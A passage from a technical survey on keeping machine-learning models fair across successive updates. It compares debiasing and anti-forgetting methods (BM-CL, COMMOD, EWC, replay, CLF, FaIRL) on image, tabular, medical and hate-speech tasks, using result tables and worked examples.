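$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{debias}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}(\theta)$$

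The second term is the penalty from learning without forgetting (LwF) or elastic weight consolidation (EWC), calculated only on examples from the well-served groups.

BM-CL handles one attribute at a time and makes a single correction after ordinary training, so the experiments don't show whether a correction for racial bias would last after a later correction for gender bias.

The table gives percent accuracy for the groups on which the ordinary model performed best and worst. Waterbirds contains pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, and CheXpert contains chest X-rays of patients in three age groups.

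| | CelebA best | CelebA worst | Waterbirds best | Waterbirds worst | CheXpert best | CheXpert worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.3 | 46.1 | 99.5 | 72.8 | 84.1 | 67.1 |
| Resampling | 92.9 | 80.1 | 94.9 | 85.5 | 81.0 | 72.7 |
| Resampling with LwF | 94.3 | 80.8 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| Resampling with EWC | 93.6 | 82.2 | 99.3 | 78.5 | 81.5 | 72.8 |

On CelebA, adding EWC to resampling improved both figures, but the worst group's gain of 2.1 points could be due to chance, since each method was run only five times. The best group was still 5.7 points less accurate than under ordinary training. On CheXpert, adding LwF also improved both figures slightly.

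On Waterbirds, adding LwF to resampling restored the best group's accuracy from 94.9% to 99.3% but lowered the worst group's from 85.5% to 79.5%, giving up about half of what resampling had gained for the worst group. The value of $\lambda$ controls this trade-off, at least when the debiasing method is GroupDRO. Higher values kept accuracy high for the best-served groups, and lower values tended to help the worst-served.

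BM-CL's group definitions may explain why protecting the best-served group can interfere with correcting the bias. In CelebA, the best-served group is men who are not blond and the worst-served is blond men. A model that tends to label men "not blond" will do well on the first group and badly on the second, so preserving its outputs for the first also preserves some of the bias. The same happens in Waterbirds, where the best-served group is land birds on land and the worst-served is water birds on land.

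The platform could have the same problem if its filter flags too many posts by Black users. The filter may classify their hateful posts very accurately and their harmless ones poorly. BM-CL would then protect the outputs for the hateful posts, which would also preserve some of the tendency to flag Black users.

The best and worst groups under ordinary training on CelebA are both men, so the 53-point difference between them is not a gender gap. The accuracy gap between blond women and blond men does measure a gender difference, and it fell from 41.1 points with ordinary training to 13.6 with resampling and 12.6 with both resampling and EWC.

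The results might also differ against a better-tuned baseline. Mansilla and colleagues used one learning rate per dataset for all methods, and Tan and colleagues found that the learning rate affects both accuracy and fairness.

### A zero-sum pattern in tabular data

Debiasing affects models trained on tables of personal records differently from those trained on images. *Software Fairness Dilemma* applied eight debiasing methods to 32 tasks, such as predicting income or credit risk, producing 256 results. The selection rate of the disadvantaged group rose significantly in 64.1% of them and fell in only 3.1%. For the privileged group, it fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%. True positive rates followed the same pattern. The paper calls this a zero-sum trade-off and contrasts it with earlier studies of image and text models, in which corrections often made the privileged group worse off without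 helping anybody.

One explanation from that earlier work is that large image models can fit nearly all their training examples while satisfying a fairness constraint, but then perform badly for every group on new data. The tabular models had an average training error of 9%, and their effects on each group were similar on training and test data.

MirrorFair, the method that most often raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate, also raised the overall selection rate by 2.3 percentage points on average. More people therefore gained a favorable decision than lost one, so "zero-sum" is too strong a term for some of these results.

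The paper also counts any favorable decision as a benefit, even if it is wrong. The false positive rate of the disadvantaged group rose in 60.9% of results, which in lending means more loans to people who will not repay. Goethals and colleagues point out that such a loan can bankrupt the borrower. BM-CL's results are measured by accuracy, which would count the same loan as an error.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* also tested applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group, which avoids the losses by leaving decisions about everyone else unchanged. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary MirrorFair in 28 of 32 tasks. The overall selection rate rose by 3.3 points instead of 2.3, so this version needs about one more place per 100 people. But the demographic parity gap was significantly larger than with ordinary MirrorFair in 16 tasks and smaller in only one. The method also requires data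 on each person's group when a decision is made, which may rule it out for the platform.

When two attributes were considered together, the selection rate fell for the most privileged of the four groups in 48.8% of results and rose for the least privileged in 67.9%. The second most privileged group gained about as often as it lost. A platform that checks only the most and least privileged groups could therefore miss losses in the groups between them.

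### Changing as few decisions as possible

A correction can leave every group's error rates unchanged and still reverse many individual decisions, if the errors fall on different people. Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-processing fairness with minimal changes*, give the example of insurance, where experts check that a model's prices are justifiable and meet customers' expectations. A correction that changes many of these prices could make much of that checking useless. Many inconsistent decisions may also reduce users' trust.

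In a later paper, Di Gennaro, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates*, turn this into an optimization problem. The new model should be as accurate as possible while reaching a fairness score of at least $\tau$ and changing at most a share $p$ of the old decisions:

$$\max_{\theta} \; a(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{fair}(\theta) \ge \tau, \quad \Pr(\hat{Y}_{\text{new}} \neq \hat{Y}_{\text{old}}) \le p$$

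With $p=0$, the new model must make exactly the same decisions as the old one. With $p=1$, this becomes an ordinary debiasing problem.

The COMMOD method keeps the old model and multiplies its score for each person by a learned factor. The score is in log-odds, which are positive for a "yes" and negative for a "no". A factor of 1 leaves the score unchanged, and a negative factor reverses the decision. For example, a factor of −0.5 turns a score of 0.4 into −0.2, which lowers the predicted probability of a "yes" from 60% to 45%.

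COMMOD's training combines the ordinary loss with adversarial removal of the protected attribute and a penalty on factors far from 1. The penalty discourages changes but sets no strict limit on their number. COMMOD calculates the factor from a few simple combinations of the input features, so experts can see which people the correction affects. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending, one combination mainly picked out older people.

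In that example, COMMOD raised the ratio between the lower and higher selection rates of two racial groups from 0.60 to 0.78, where 1 means parity. It changed 8% of predictions, and accuracy fell from 66% to 62%. A net loss of 4 points means that about 6% of predictions became wrong and 2% became right, so about three quarters of the changed predictions had originally matched the recorded outcome. At similar levels of fairness and accuracy, COMMOD changed fewer predictions than competing methods, although the difference was small for weak corrections. The experiments used two datasets and corrected only for race.

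When a model is corrected several times, its owner also has to decide which earlier version to compare it with. If four corrections each change 8% of the previous version's decisions, as many as 32% could end up different from the original model's.

Keeping old decisions is wrong when those decisions are themselves unjust. In the first filter example, the platform could close the race gap by clearing 30 of the wrongly flagged posts by Black users. Those 30 posts make up 1.25% of the 2,400 decisions, including those on hateful posts, so a rule that allowed only 1% of decisions to change would leave at least six of the 30 wrong flags in place.

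It may also be unclear which decisions are unjust. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) corrected only decisions that an audit had flagged as individually biased. On a dataset for predicting income, this raised the ratio of women's selection rate to men's from 0.08 to 0.45, still well below the common standard of 0.8. The remaining difference came from features correlated with sex, such as education and working hours. Whether to change more decisions depends on whether one sees these features as fair measures of merit or as products of past discrimination.

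*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, a study of EU non-discrimination law, similarly distinguishes bias-preserving fairness measures, which take existing outcomes as their standard, from bias-transforming measures, which can challenge those outcomes. It recommends bias-transforming measures to support substantive equality. The distinction also affects how to interpret COMMOD's accuracy loss on COMPAS, because a prediction that matches a biased record is not necessarily right.

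### Which aims conflict

An owner can often meet several of the five aims together. A perfect filter would have equal false positive rates without harming any group or changing any correct decision, so an owner doesn't have to choose between groups when a better model could avoid the errors. No fairness target requires a model to get worse at general abilities such as translation, so an owner can treat that loss as a fault in the method.

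Some fairness measures conflict with accuracy, and Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason. If 100 of 1,000 posts from one group are hateful and 200 of 1,000 from another, a filter that satisfies parity must make at least 100 errors on the 2,000 posts, so its accuracy can't exceed 95%. The filter's owner has to decide whether parity justifies that loss, or choose a measure that allows for groups differing in how many of their posts are hateful.

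Keeping the number of changed decisions small can conflict with protecting well-served groups. Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 people from a privileged group and 120 of 400 from a disadvantaged one. Raising the disadvantaged group's rate to 50% takes 80 changed decisions, while lowering the privileged group's rate to 30% takes only 20. Di Gennaro and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changes, the best ratio between the two groups' selection rates always comes from changing decisions in only one group. In this example that is the privileged group, so an owner who wants to avoid levelling down must change four times as many decisions.

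Preserving an earlier fairness gain can conflict with reducing errors for one group. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts from each racial group after the racial correction, and the gender stage then lowers the rate for white users to 1%. Neither group is worse off, but the race gap is now 4 percentage points, which exceeds a tolerance of 3. If the platform can't reduce the rate for Black users any further, it can meet the target only by wrongly flagging more posts by white users.

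*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes several principles of justice that an owner can turn into mathematical constraints, and they lead to different conclusions here. Under strict equality, raising the rate for white users is an improvement. Under maximin, which ranks systems by how their worst-off group fares, it makes no difference, because the rate for Black users is 5% either way. Sufficientarianism requires that everyone have enough, so with a limit of 6% for each group, the filter is acceptable as it is.

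## Do general methods against forgetting also keep a model fair?

Between bias corrections, the platform also updates its filter for ordinary reasons, such as new slang or a new kind of threat. The loss for these updates contains no fairness term. Replay, EWC and similar methods can help the filter stay accurate on older posts, but they do not guarantee that the gaps between groups stay small. Studies of face images, chest X-rays and language models have tested this, with conflicting results. Most did not reduce a gap before the updates began, so they show whether gaps grow during ordinary training, not whether an earlier correction lasts.

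### Training on one group at a time

The most favorable results come from Churamani and colleagues, who trained models on faces from one gender or racial group after another. They used two datasets. RAF-DB contains about 15,000 photos, each labeled with one of seven expressions. BP4D contains about 150,000 labeled video frames of 41 people, in which the model has to detect 12 facial muscle movements. Besides replay and EWC, they tested three relatives of EWC:

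- EWC-Online keeps one running total of importance values instead of a separate penalty for each earlier stage.
- Synaptic intelligence (SI) estimates how important each weight is while training is still going on.
- Memory aware synapses (MAS) measures how strongly the model's outputs react to a change in each weight, which requires no labels.

The table shows accuracy for men and women on RAF-DB, followed by four fairness scores. Each score is the ratio of the lowest to the highest group accuracy, so 1 means parity.

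| Method | Men, RAF-DB | Women, RAF-DB | Gender score, RAF-DB | Race score, RAF-DB | Gender score, BP4D | Race score, BP4D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 59.6% | 73.0% | 0.816 | 0.937 | 0.941 | 0.858 |
| Joint training | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0.954 | 0.974 | 0.994 | 0.901 |
| EWC | 73.5% | 74.8% | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.943 |
| EWC-Online | 73.6% | 75.6% | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.957 |
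| SI | 73.9% | 73.9% | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| MAS | 74.5% | 75.3% | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.967 | 0.909 |
| Replay | 73.8% | 79.9% | 0.923 | 0.974 | 0.954 | 0.974 |

On RAF-DB, the four methods with weight penalties were fairer than joint training for both gender and race. But much of the gap they closed came from the order of training. The men's photos came first, and sequential fine-tuning left men 13.4 points behind women, compared with 3.5 points under joint training. Keeping the model from forgetting men's faces was enough to remove most of that gap.

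A method with a better fairness score can also be less accurate for one group without being more accurate for the other. On RAF-DB, SI has an almost perfect gender score and replay has the lowest of the five methods, yet replay was 6 points more accurate than SI for women and about equally accurate for men. Compared with joint training, SI gained 1.5 points for men and lost 2 for women, so part of its parity comes from lower accuracy for women.

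On BP4D, none of the five methods had a higher gender score than joint training. Kara, Churamani and Gunes (2021) acknowledge in a short companion paper, *Towards Fair Affective Robotics*, that the methods with weight penalties trade fairness for accuracy on this dataset. These methods still scored better on race than most of the ordinary debiasing methods compared.

Accuracy also changed a lot between stages, which the final scores don't show. In the race experiment on BP4D, the models learned from data on Black, Asian, white and Latino people, in that order. After the third stage, accuracy for the first two groups was on average 13 to 16 points lower than right after their own stages, whichever method the team used. After the fourth stage, it was about 3 points higher than right after their own stages. Anyone who deployed the model after the third stage would probably have seen a large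 gap in accuracy that disadvantaged Black and Asian people.

Churamani and colleagues found no significant effect of the order in which the groups arrived. *FairDD* (Luo and Gu, 2024) did find one in a skin disease classifier whose loss includes a fairness term. The classifier's equalized odds gap was 11.1 points when light skin came first and 6.6 points when dark skin came first.

### Adding diseases to an X-ray classifier

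In a class-incremental study, the model learns new output classes at each stage, and all the groups are present throughout. In *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024) trained a model to recognize two or three new diseases at each of five stages. They used two chest X-ray collections, CheXpert with 12 diseases and ChestX-ray14 with 14.

Each stage's images have labels only for that stage's diseases, even if an image also shows a disease from an earlier stage. Learning without forgetting (LwF) supplies the old model's probabilities for the earlier diseases. Pseudo-labelling is similar but turns these probabilities into yes-or-no labels. Similar images can have contradictory labels at different stages, which causes problems for replay.

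The fairness measure is the difference in true positive rates between groups, averaged over all diseases. In the table, a positive sex gap means the model detects disease at a higher rate in men than in women, and a positive age gap means it does so at a higher rate in people under 20 than in people over 60. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that an image with a disease scores higher than one without it, so random guessing gives 0.5.

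| Method | AUC, CheXpert | Sex gap | Age gap | AUC, ChestX-ray14 | Sex gap | Age gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.78 | 0.8 | 14.8 | 0.78 | −1.0 | −2.4 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.55 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.57 | 1.6 | −11.5 |
| Replay | 0.60 | −1.3 | 6.5 | 0.60 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| LwF | 0.68 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.69 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 0.68 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
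| LwF with replay | 0.67 | −0.2 | 2.3 | 0.65 | −2.1 | −0.2 |

Sequential fine-tuning has some of the smallest gaps on CheXpert, but only because the model is nearly useless for everyone. Ceccon and colleagues therefore leave fine-tuning and replay out of their fairness analysis. Of the remaining methods, they prefer pseudo-labelling, which has the highest AUC and almost no sex gap on either dataset. LwF is nearly as accurate on CheXpert but raises the sex gap from 0.8 to 2.8 points, which could mean more missed diagnoses in women. Combining LwF with replay gives the smallest age gaps.

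These gaps may understate how unfair the models are. The average keeps the sign of each difference, so a model that misses one disease more often in women and another more often in men could have a gap of zero. The age gap always compares the youngest group with the oldest, but with LwF and replay combined, these were no longer the best-served and worst-served groups, so the largest age difference was bigger than the table shows.

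### Eleven deepfake generators in date order

Das and colleagues provide the broadest test. They trained a detector to tell real faces from fakes made by 11 generators, using the datasets in the order they appeared between January 2019 and September 2023. The sequence contains about 1.4 million training images. They trained only on the labels "real" and "fake", and used demographic labels only afterwards, to measure the gaps between groups. They ran every method five times.

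The six methods fall into three families. EWC penalizes changes to important weights. DER++ and GradMatch are replay methods with a memory of 3,000 images. DER++ also stores the model's earlier outputs and keeps the new outputs close to them. GradMatch picks images whose combined effect on training resembles that of a much larger set. SOYO, S-Prompts and PINA leave a pretrained image model frozen and learn a small set of extra parameters, such as a prompt, for each generator. For each new image, they choose the set that seems to fit it best.

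Some of these methods kept their accuracy well. By the end, average accuracy over all generators was about 93% for SOYO and 88% for both replay methods, compared with nearly 99% for a model retrained on all the data so far. Sequential fine-tuning fell to 46.6% by the fifth generator and recovered only modestly, and EWC did little better.

The four fairness measures are demographic parity, equalized odds, equal opportunity and the accuracy gap. The last two are

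$$F_{\text{EOP}} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g} \left| \mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{TPR} \right|, \qquad F_{\text{OAE}} = \max_g \mathrm{Acc}_g - \min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g$$

where $G$ is the set of groups, $\mathrm{TPR}_g$ is the share of fakes that the detector catches in group $g$, and $\mathrm{Acc}_g$ is its accuracy for that group. Equal opportunity averages over the groups, while the accuracy gap depends only on the best-served and worst-served ones. There are five age groups, two genders, ten skin tones and six combinations of gender with light, medium or dark skin.

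The next table shows gaps for images from the first generator after training on all 11, in percentage points.

| Method | Age, accuracy gap | Gender, accuracy gap | Skin tone, accuracy gap | Skin tone, equalized odds | Gender and skin tone, accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first generator only | 6.0 | 0.2 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 10.5 |
| All data kept | 2.0 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 11.5 | 2.1 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 10.4 | 11.9 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 32.0 |
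| EWC | 10.9 | 8.6 | 45.7 | 38.8 | 30.3 |
| DER++ | 21.5 | 2.9 | 28.8 | 28.1 | 23.3 |
| GradMatch | 22.1 | 3.3 | 23.1 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| SOYO | 13.7 | 1.2 | 54.7 | 23.1 | 20.1 |
| S-Prompts | 16.6 | 1.9 | 28.6 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| PINA | 11.0 | 1.7 | 53.1 | 24.1 | 22.8 |

SOYO is the most accurate of the six methods and has the largest accuracy gap between skin tones, at 54.7 points. The gap is 41.4 points under sequential fine-tuning and 6.2 when the detector keeps all the data. A 54.7-point gap means that SOYO's accuracy for the worst-served skin tone is at most 45.3%, which is worse than guessing. Its overall accuracy on the same generator is still above 90%, so that skin tone must make up less than a fifth of the test images.

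SOYO looks much better on the other measures. Its equalized odds gap for skin tone is about half that of sequential fine-tuning. With the ten skin tones merged into three bands and combined with gender, its accuracy gap is 20.1 points instead of 32.0. The ten-tone accuracy gap can reveal serious harm to one small group that an average or a broader grouping hides, but it is also the measure most affected by chance when groups are small.

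Das and colleagues conclude that continual learning mostly makes detectors less fair. Six methods, four measures and four sets of groups give 96 fairness gaps for the first generator. All 96 are larger than the corresponding gaps after training on that generator alone, but only 20 are larger than under sequential fine-tuning, and 16 of those concern age. The methods usually reduced the damage that further training does to fairness, but didn't prevent it.

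Sequential fine-tuning is also a misleading baseline for comparing age gaps. Its accuracy on the first generator fell by more than half, which leaves less room for accuracy to differ between age groups. EWC and PINA have slightly larger age gaps than sequential fine-tuning, but the differences are below 1 point and well within the variation between runs.

The table's first row is also an imperfect baseline for SOYO, S-Prompts and PINA, because it comes from a detector whose weights could all change, while these three methods freeze most of theirs. SOYO's skin-tone gap may already have been above 7.0 points after training on the first generator, so later training may not account for all of the rise to 54.7.

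The clearest success is in reducing gender gaps. With SOYO, S-Prompts and PINA, none of the four gender gaps exceeded 2.4 points, compared with 8.9 to 17.6 points under sequential fine-tuning. The training data contain similar numbers of men and women, but that can't fully explain the small gaps, since EWC trained on the same data and ended with gender gaps of 6.9 to 15.4 points.

SOYO's gaps also changed very little on generators 8 to 10, but these generators came late in the sequence, so the gaps had only one to three more stages in which to widen.

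### Why average forgetting says little about the gaps

A method that loses little accuracy can still let a gap grow, because overall accuracy is an average. Let $f_g$ be the accuracy that group $g$ loses during later training and $w_g$ its share of the test data. Overall forgetting and the change in the accuracy gap between groups A and B are

$$f = \sum_g w_g f_g, \qquad \Delta_{\text{gap}} = f_B - f_A$$

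where the gap is A's accuracy minus B's. Suppose group B makes up 10% of the data. If A loses 4 points and B loses 24, overall accuracy falls by only 6 points, but the gap grows by 20. If both lose 30 points, the gap does not change at all.

The results for individual generators fit this pattern. With DER++, accuracy on the third generator fell by about 6 points after the detector learned it, yet the accuracy gap between age groups grew most on that generator. With GradMatch, the age gap grew more on the third generator than on the fifth, although accuracy fell by about 6% on the third and 20% on the fifth.

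The results also depend on the fairness measure. In several cases the demographic parity gap shrank while the accuracy gap grew, because the detector flagged the groups at more similar rates but judged some of them less accurately. Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity applies here too. The detector that kept all the data was nearly perfect but still had a parity gap of 25.2 points between skin tones, most likely because the share of fakes in the test images differs by skin tone.

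Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, measure uneven forgetting directly. They subtract overall forgetting from the forgetting for one group and call the result biased forgetting:

$$\text{BiasedForgetting}_g = f_g - f$$

They trained Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, first on a bias or safety task and then on ordinary questions about science or common sense. This is closer to the platform's problem because the first stage taught the model something about bias that later training could erase. In one pair of tasks, the model learned to recognize toxic statements about 13 groups and then to answer yes-or-no questions about common sense. Its accuracy on the toxic statements fell by 38 points to 53%, close to guessing, and the worst-affected group lost 10 points more than the average.

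Bias training was generally more fragile than other training. After learning BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes, the model answered 98% of its questions correctly. After further training on school science questions, it answered only 55%. In the opposite order, its accuracy on the science questions fell by just 1 point. Ung and colleagues explain this partly by the shape of the loss. If later training moves each weight $i$ by a distance $d_i$, the old loss rises by at most about

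$$\frac{\rho}{2} \sum_i d_i^2$$

where $\rho$ is the steepest curvature of the old loss around the first solution. Two of the three bias and safety tasks ended in places with much steeper curvature than the ordinary tasks, so the same movement of the weights could do more damage. Curvature explained most of the variation in forgetting, but there were only six tasks.

In a third stage, the team trained the model on the bias or safety task again. Using a random 5% of the task's data, or about 110 examples for the toxicity task, nearly restored the original accuracy. This is encouraging for an owner who can keep a few old examples. But Ung and colleagues report only the overall recovery, which, given the formula, doesn't show whether the worst-affected groups recovered too.

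### Is under-representation the cause?

Small groups have less influence on training, so one would expect a model to forget them first. Das and colleagues tested this by comparing each group's share of the training data with a measure of how well one method from each family protects the group:

- For GradMatch, they measured memory share, the proportion of stored images that belong to the group.
- For SOYO, they measured routing accuracy, which is how often the method chooses the parameters of the generator that an image actually comes from.
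- For EWC, they measured Fisher similarity, which compares the weights that matter for the group's images with those that matter for all images from the same generator. A low value means that EWC protects the wrong weights for that group.

Memory share closely followed the training data, so small groups get few places in the memory, as with reservoir sampling.

The other two measures followed group size much less closely. Children and seniors were about equally rare, but SOYO chose the right parameters for children as often as for adults. It was right for fewer than half of the images of people with the darkest skin tones and for 50% to 60% of those with the lightest, although the darkest tones had more training data. EWC protected dark-skinned women, who made up about 12% of the data, better than medium-skinned women, who made up about 34%. It did protect light-skinned men and women less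 well, as expected from their small numbers.

Ung and colleagues' results also suggest that group size isn't the only cause of uneven forgetting. They gave every group the same number of examples in the bias and safety tasks, and forgetting was still uneven. In the toxicity task, forgetting was greatest for statements about Muslims, whichever of the three ordinary tasks came next. However, some groups might have appeared more often than others in the text Llama 2 was first trained on.

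Another possible cause is that training on new data moves the model's weights in a direction that harms some groups more than others. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (2024) derives conditions under which this happens when all new examples count equally, and proposes weighting the examples differently to prevent it.

The deepfake experiment does not show how much each of these causes contributes to the final gaps. Routing accuracy and Fisher similarity measure how a method treats a group, not how many of that group's images the detector misclassifies. The detector may still classify an image correctly when the method matches it with another generator's parameters. Rebalancing the training data and repeating the whole sequence could show how much of the gaps is due to group size.

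### When forgetting reduces bias

Protection against forgetting preserves whatever the model has learned, including its biases. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (Süalp and Rezaei, 2025) compares two language models with 7 billion parameters each, one trained in the ordinary way and the other grown from a smaller model by stacking copies of its layers. Süalp and Rezaei trained both models first to simplify text, then to reply with empathy, and then to ask questions.

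The stereotype rate is how often a model finds the more stereotypical of two sentences more probable. As with StereoSet, 50% is ideal.

| | Stereotype rate before | Stereotype rate after | Reading comprehension before | Reading comprehension after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 63.4% | 55.8% | 37.1% | 31.4% |
| Stacked model | 60.7% | 61.3% | 36.7% | 33.7% |

The stacked model forgot less about reading and kept its stereotypes, while the ordinary model lost some of both. The ordinary model may have unlearned certain stereotypes, or it may have become worse at telling sentences apart, which would also move its rate towards 50%. With only two models and one order of tasks, the experiment can't separate these explanations, but it shows why low forgetting is not a substitute for measuring bias.

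### Why the studies disagree

Das and colleagues attribute much of the earlier optimism to experiments that present demographic groups separately. In those experiments, a method that prevents ordinary forgetting also narrows the gap. In the deepfake sequence, the generators change but every stage contains a mixture of people, so a method can retain most of what it learned about a generator and still fail one group. The platform's updates would normally be closer to the deepfake sequence, since each new batch of posts comes from all kinds of users. Groups are more likely to arrive separately when a service expands, for example when a hospital extends a model from adults to children.

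Mansilla and colleagues also found that protection against forgetting can support fairness. But their BM-CL method combines this protection with a debiasing loss, so it isn't a test of whether general protection is enough on its own.

The fairness measures do not fully explain the disagreement. The score that Churamani and colleagues use can also be estimated for the deepfake detectors. For gender, SOYO's accuracy gap of 1.2 points corresponds to a score of about 0.99, similar to the best results on faces. For skin tone, its score can be at most 0.45, far below any score in the face experiments. The face datasets divided people into at most four racial groups, which may have concealed similar failures in smaller groups.

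The experiments also differ in their number of stages. EWC did well over the two to four stages of the face experiments, but it had lost much of its accuracy by the end of the 11-stage deepfake sequence. This overall loss of accuracy could have caused its gender gaps there, and the face experiments were too short to show whether the same would have happened with more stages.

The studies also use different baselines. Churamani and colleagues mainly test whether a method is fairer than sequential fine-tuning, joint training or ordinary debiasing. Das and colleagues test whether the detector is still as fair as it was before the updates, which is a stricter test and the one that matters to an owner with a fairness target. If a filter's race gap is 2 points after correction and grows to 5 after a year of updates, it exceeds a tolerance of 3, even if the gap would have reached 10 without replay.

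## How can a single set of weights hold several corrections?

The four methods in this section build fairness into the training of one shared model, unlike ordinary replay and weight penalties. Only the experiments with CLF, the framework from HateDebias, change the bias attribute from stage to stage. The experiments with FaIRL and FSW add new classes and keep the protected attribute fixed, while those with MacFRL change the inputs.

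### CLF: limiting how far representations move

In CLF, BERT turns a tweet into a list of numbers $h$, which two small networks then process. One produces a generic representation $g$, intended to hold what all stages share, and the other produces a bias-specific representation $s$, intended to hold what is particular to one attribute. The final classifier uses both, so $s$ still influences whether the filter flags a tweet.

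The full loss at stage $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \alpha \mathcal{L}_d + \sigma \big(\mathcal{L}_g + \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big)$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary loss for recognizing hate speech, on current and replayed tweets.
- $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the loss of the chosen correction method, such as contrastive learning (CL), for the current attribute.
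- $\mathcal{L}_g$ and $\mathcal{L}_s$ penalize drift, which is the distance between the representations that the previous model and the current model give the same tweet.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the loss of a small classifier that predicts from $s$ which stage a tweet belongs to.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ set the strength of the correction and of the last three terms. If $g_t(x)$ is the generic representation of tweet $x$ at stage $t$, its drift penalty is the average over current and replayed tweets of

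$$\lVert g_{t-1}(x) - g_t(x) \rVert_2$$

The penalty for $s$ has the same form.

During a gender stage, no term in this loss measures the race gap. The drift penalties preserve the race correction only by keeping the representations close to the old ones. This also preserves some of the gender bias, as learning without forgetting does.

The stage classifier's labels are only stage numbers, although Lin and colleagues describe it as identifying the type of bias in a text. On this benchmark, the four subsets are random samples of the same tweets, so the subset of a new tweet can't be predicted from its wording. The classifier could still learn to tell replayed tweets from current ones, because CLF selects difficult tweets for replay.

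For replay, CLF selects the 5% or 10% of tweets from an earlier stage whose annotated labels got the lowest probability from the model. The reasoning is that a gap between groups comes from errors concentrated in one group, so retraining on errors should narrow it. But the rule ignores the author's group. It also favors mislabeled tweets, since a good model will often give a wrong label a low probability. If annotators mistook harmless tweets in African-American English for hate, as Sap and colleagues found they tend to, CLF may replay those mistakes.

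How much old data the platform must keep depends on when it selects tweets for memory. One part of the paper describes sampling tweets once, after the stage they belong to, which means storing 291 or 582 tweets per stage. Another part and the pseudocode describe selecting again from every earlier dataset at each new stage. The platform would then have to keep all 17,457 earlier tweets by the fourth stage, as much old data as joint training needs.

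CLF needs hate labels for current and stored tweets. It doesn't use old race labels after the race stage. But the formula for $\mathcal{L}_d$ also covers the replayed tweets, so a gender correction that uses author labels would need the gender of the people who wrote the race-stage tweets. HateDebias has those labels, although they count as hidden under its rules, and a platform may never have collected them.

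The ablation removes the split into two representations and its three loss terms, leaving only the replay of difficult tweets. The table also includes ordinary replay for comparison. The false positive rates are estimates, calculated as before by assuming that 27% of the test tweets are hateful.

| Correction | Version | AAB | Accuracy | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CL | Ordinary replay | 6.26 | 87.2% | 9.9% |
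| CL | Replay of difficult tweets | 5.32 | 83.7% | 14.4% |
| CL | Complete CLF | 4.36 | 83.9% | 13.1% |
| ATC | Ordinary replay | 6.20 | 87.2% | 9.2% |
| ATC | Replay of difficult tweets | 5.71 | 85.7% | 9.0% |
| ATC | Complete CLF | 4.88 | 83.9% | 14.2% |

Each component seems to narrow the gaps by 0.5 to 1 point, which is at or below the limit of what the test set can detect. The effects also vary across attributes. With CL, removing the representation terms raised the gender gap from 2.79 to 4.78 points but lowered the ethnicity gap from 4.84 to 4.24.

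Lin and colleagues write that removing these terms raised accuracy with both corrections, but their results show a rise of 1.9 points with ATC and a fall of 0.3 with CL. With CL, the loss of accuracy comes from replaying difficult tweets, which also seems to make the filter flag many more harmless ones. With ATC, most of the extra false positives appear when the representation terms are added. With either correction, the complete method wrongly flags about 1.3 to 1.5 times as many harmless tweets as ordinary replay.

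More replay did not help either. Storing 15% of each stage instead of 10% raised the AAB with CL from 4.36 to 5.15.

### FaIRL: separating classes while hiding the attribute

*Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning* (Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2023) introduces FaIRL, which trains a network to produce representations that reveal a person's profession but not their gender. It measures both properties by counting the bits needed to encode the representations.

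Vectors that point in many different directions take more bits to record than vectors that are nearly alike. Let $Z$ be a matrix whose $n$ columns are vectors of length $d$. The number of bits per vector needed to record them with an error of about $\varepsilon$ is

$$R(Z) = \frac{1}{2} \log_2 \det\left(I + \frac{d}{n\varepsilon^2} ZZ^\top\right)$$

Suppose the vectors fall into groups, with $n_j$ vectors $Z_j$ in group $j$. Recording each group separately takes

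$$R_c(Z \mid \text{groups}) = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{2n} \log_2 \det\left(I + \frac{d}{n_j\varepsilon^2} Z_j Z_j^\top\right)$$

The rate reduction $\Delta R = R - R_c$ is the number of bits saved by knowing each sample's group. It is large when each group is compact and points in its own direction, and zero when the groups look the same.

If a network gives each of two nurses the vector (1, 0) and each of two surgeons the vector (0, 1), with $d=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$, then $R = 1$ and $R_c = 0.79$ for the grouping by profession, so $\Delta R = 0.21$. The rate reduction for gender depends on the genders of the people in each job.

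| Representations | $\Delta R$ for profession | $\Delta R$ for gender |
|---|---|---|
| All four people have the same vector | 0 | 0 |
| One vector per profession, one man and one woman in each | 0.21 | 0 |
| One vector per profession, all nurses women and all surgeons men | 0.21 | 0.21 |

FaIRL is designed to produce the middle row. In the last row, the network can't remove gender information without also making the professions indistinguishable. Real professions fall between these two cases, so some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid.

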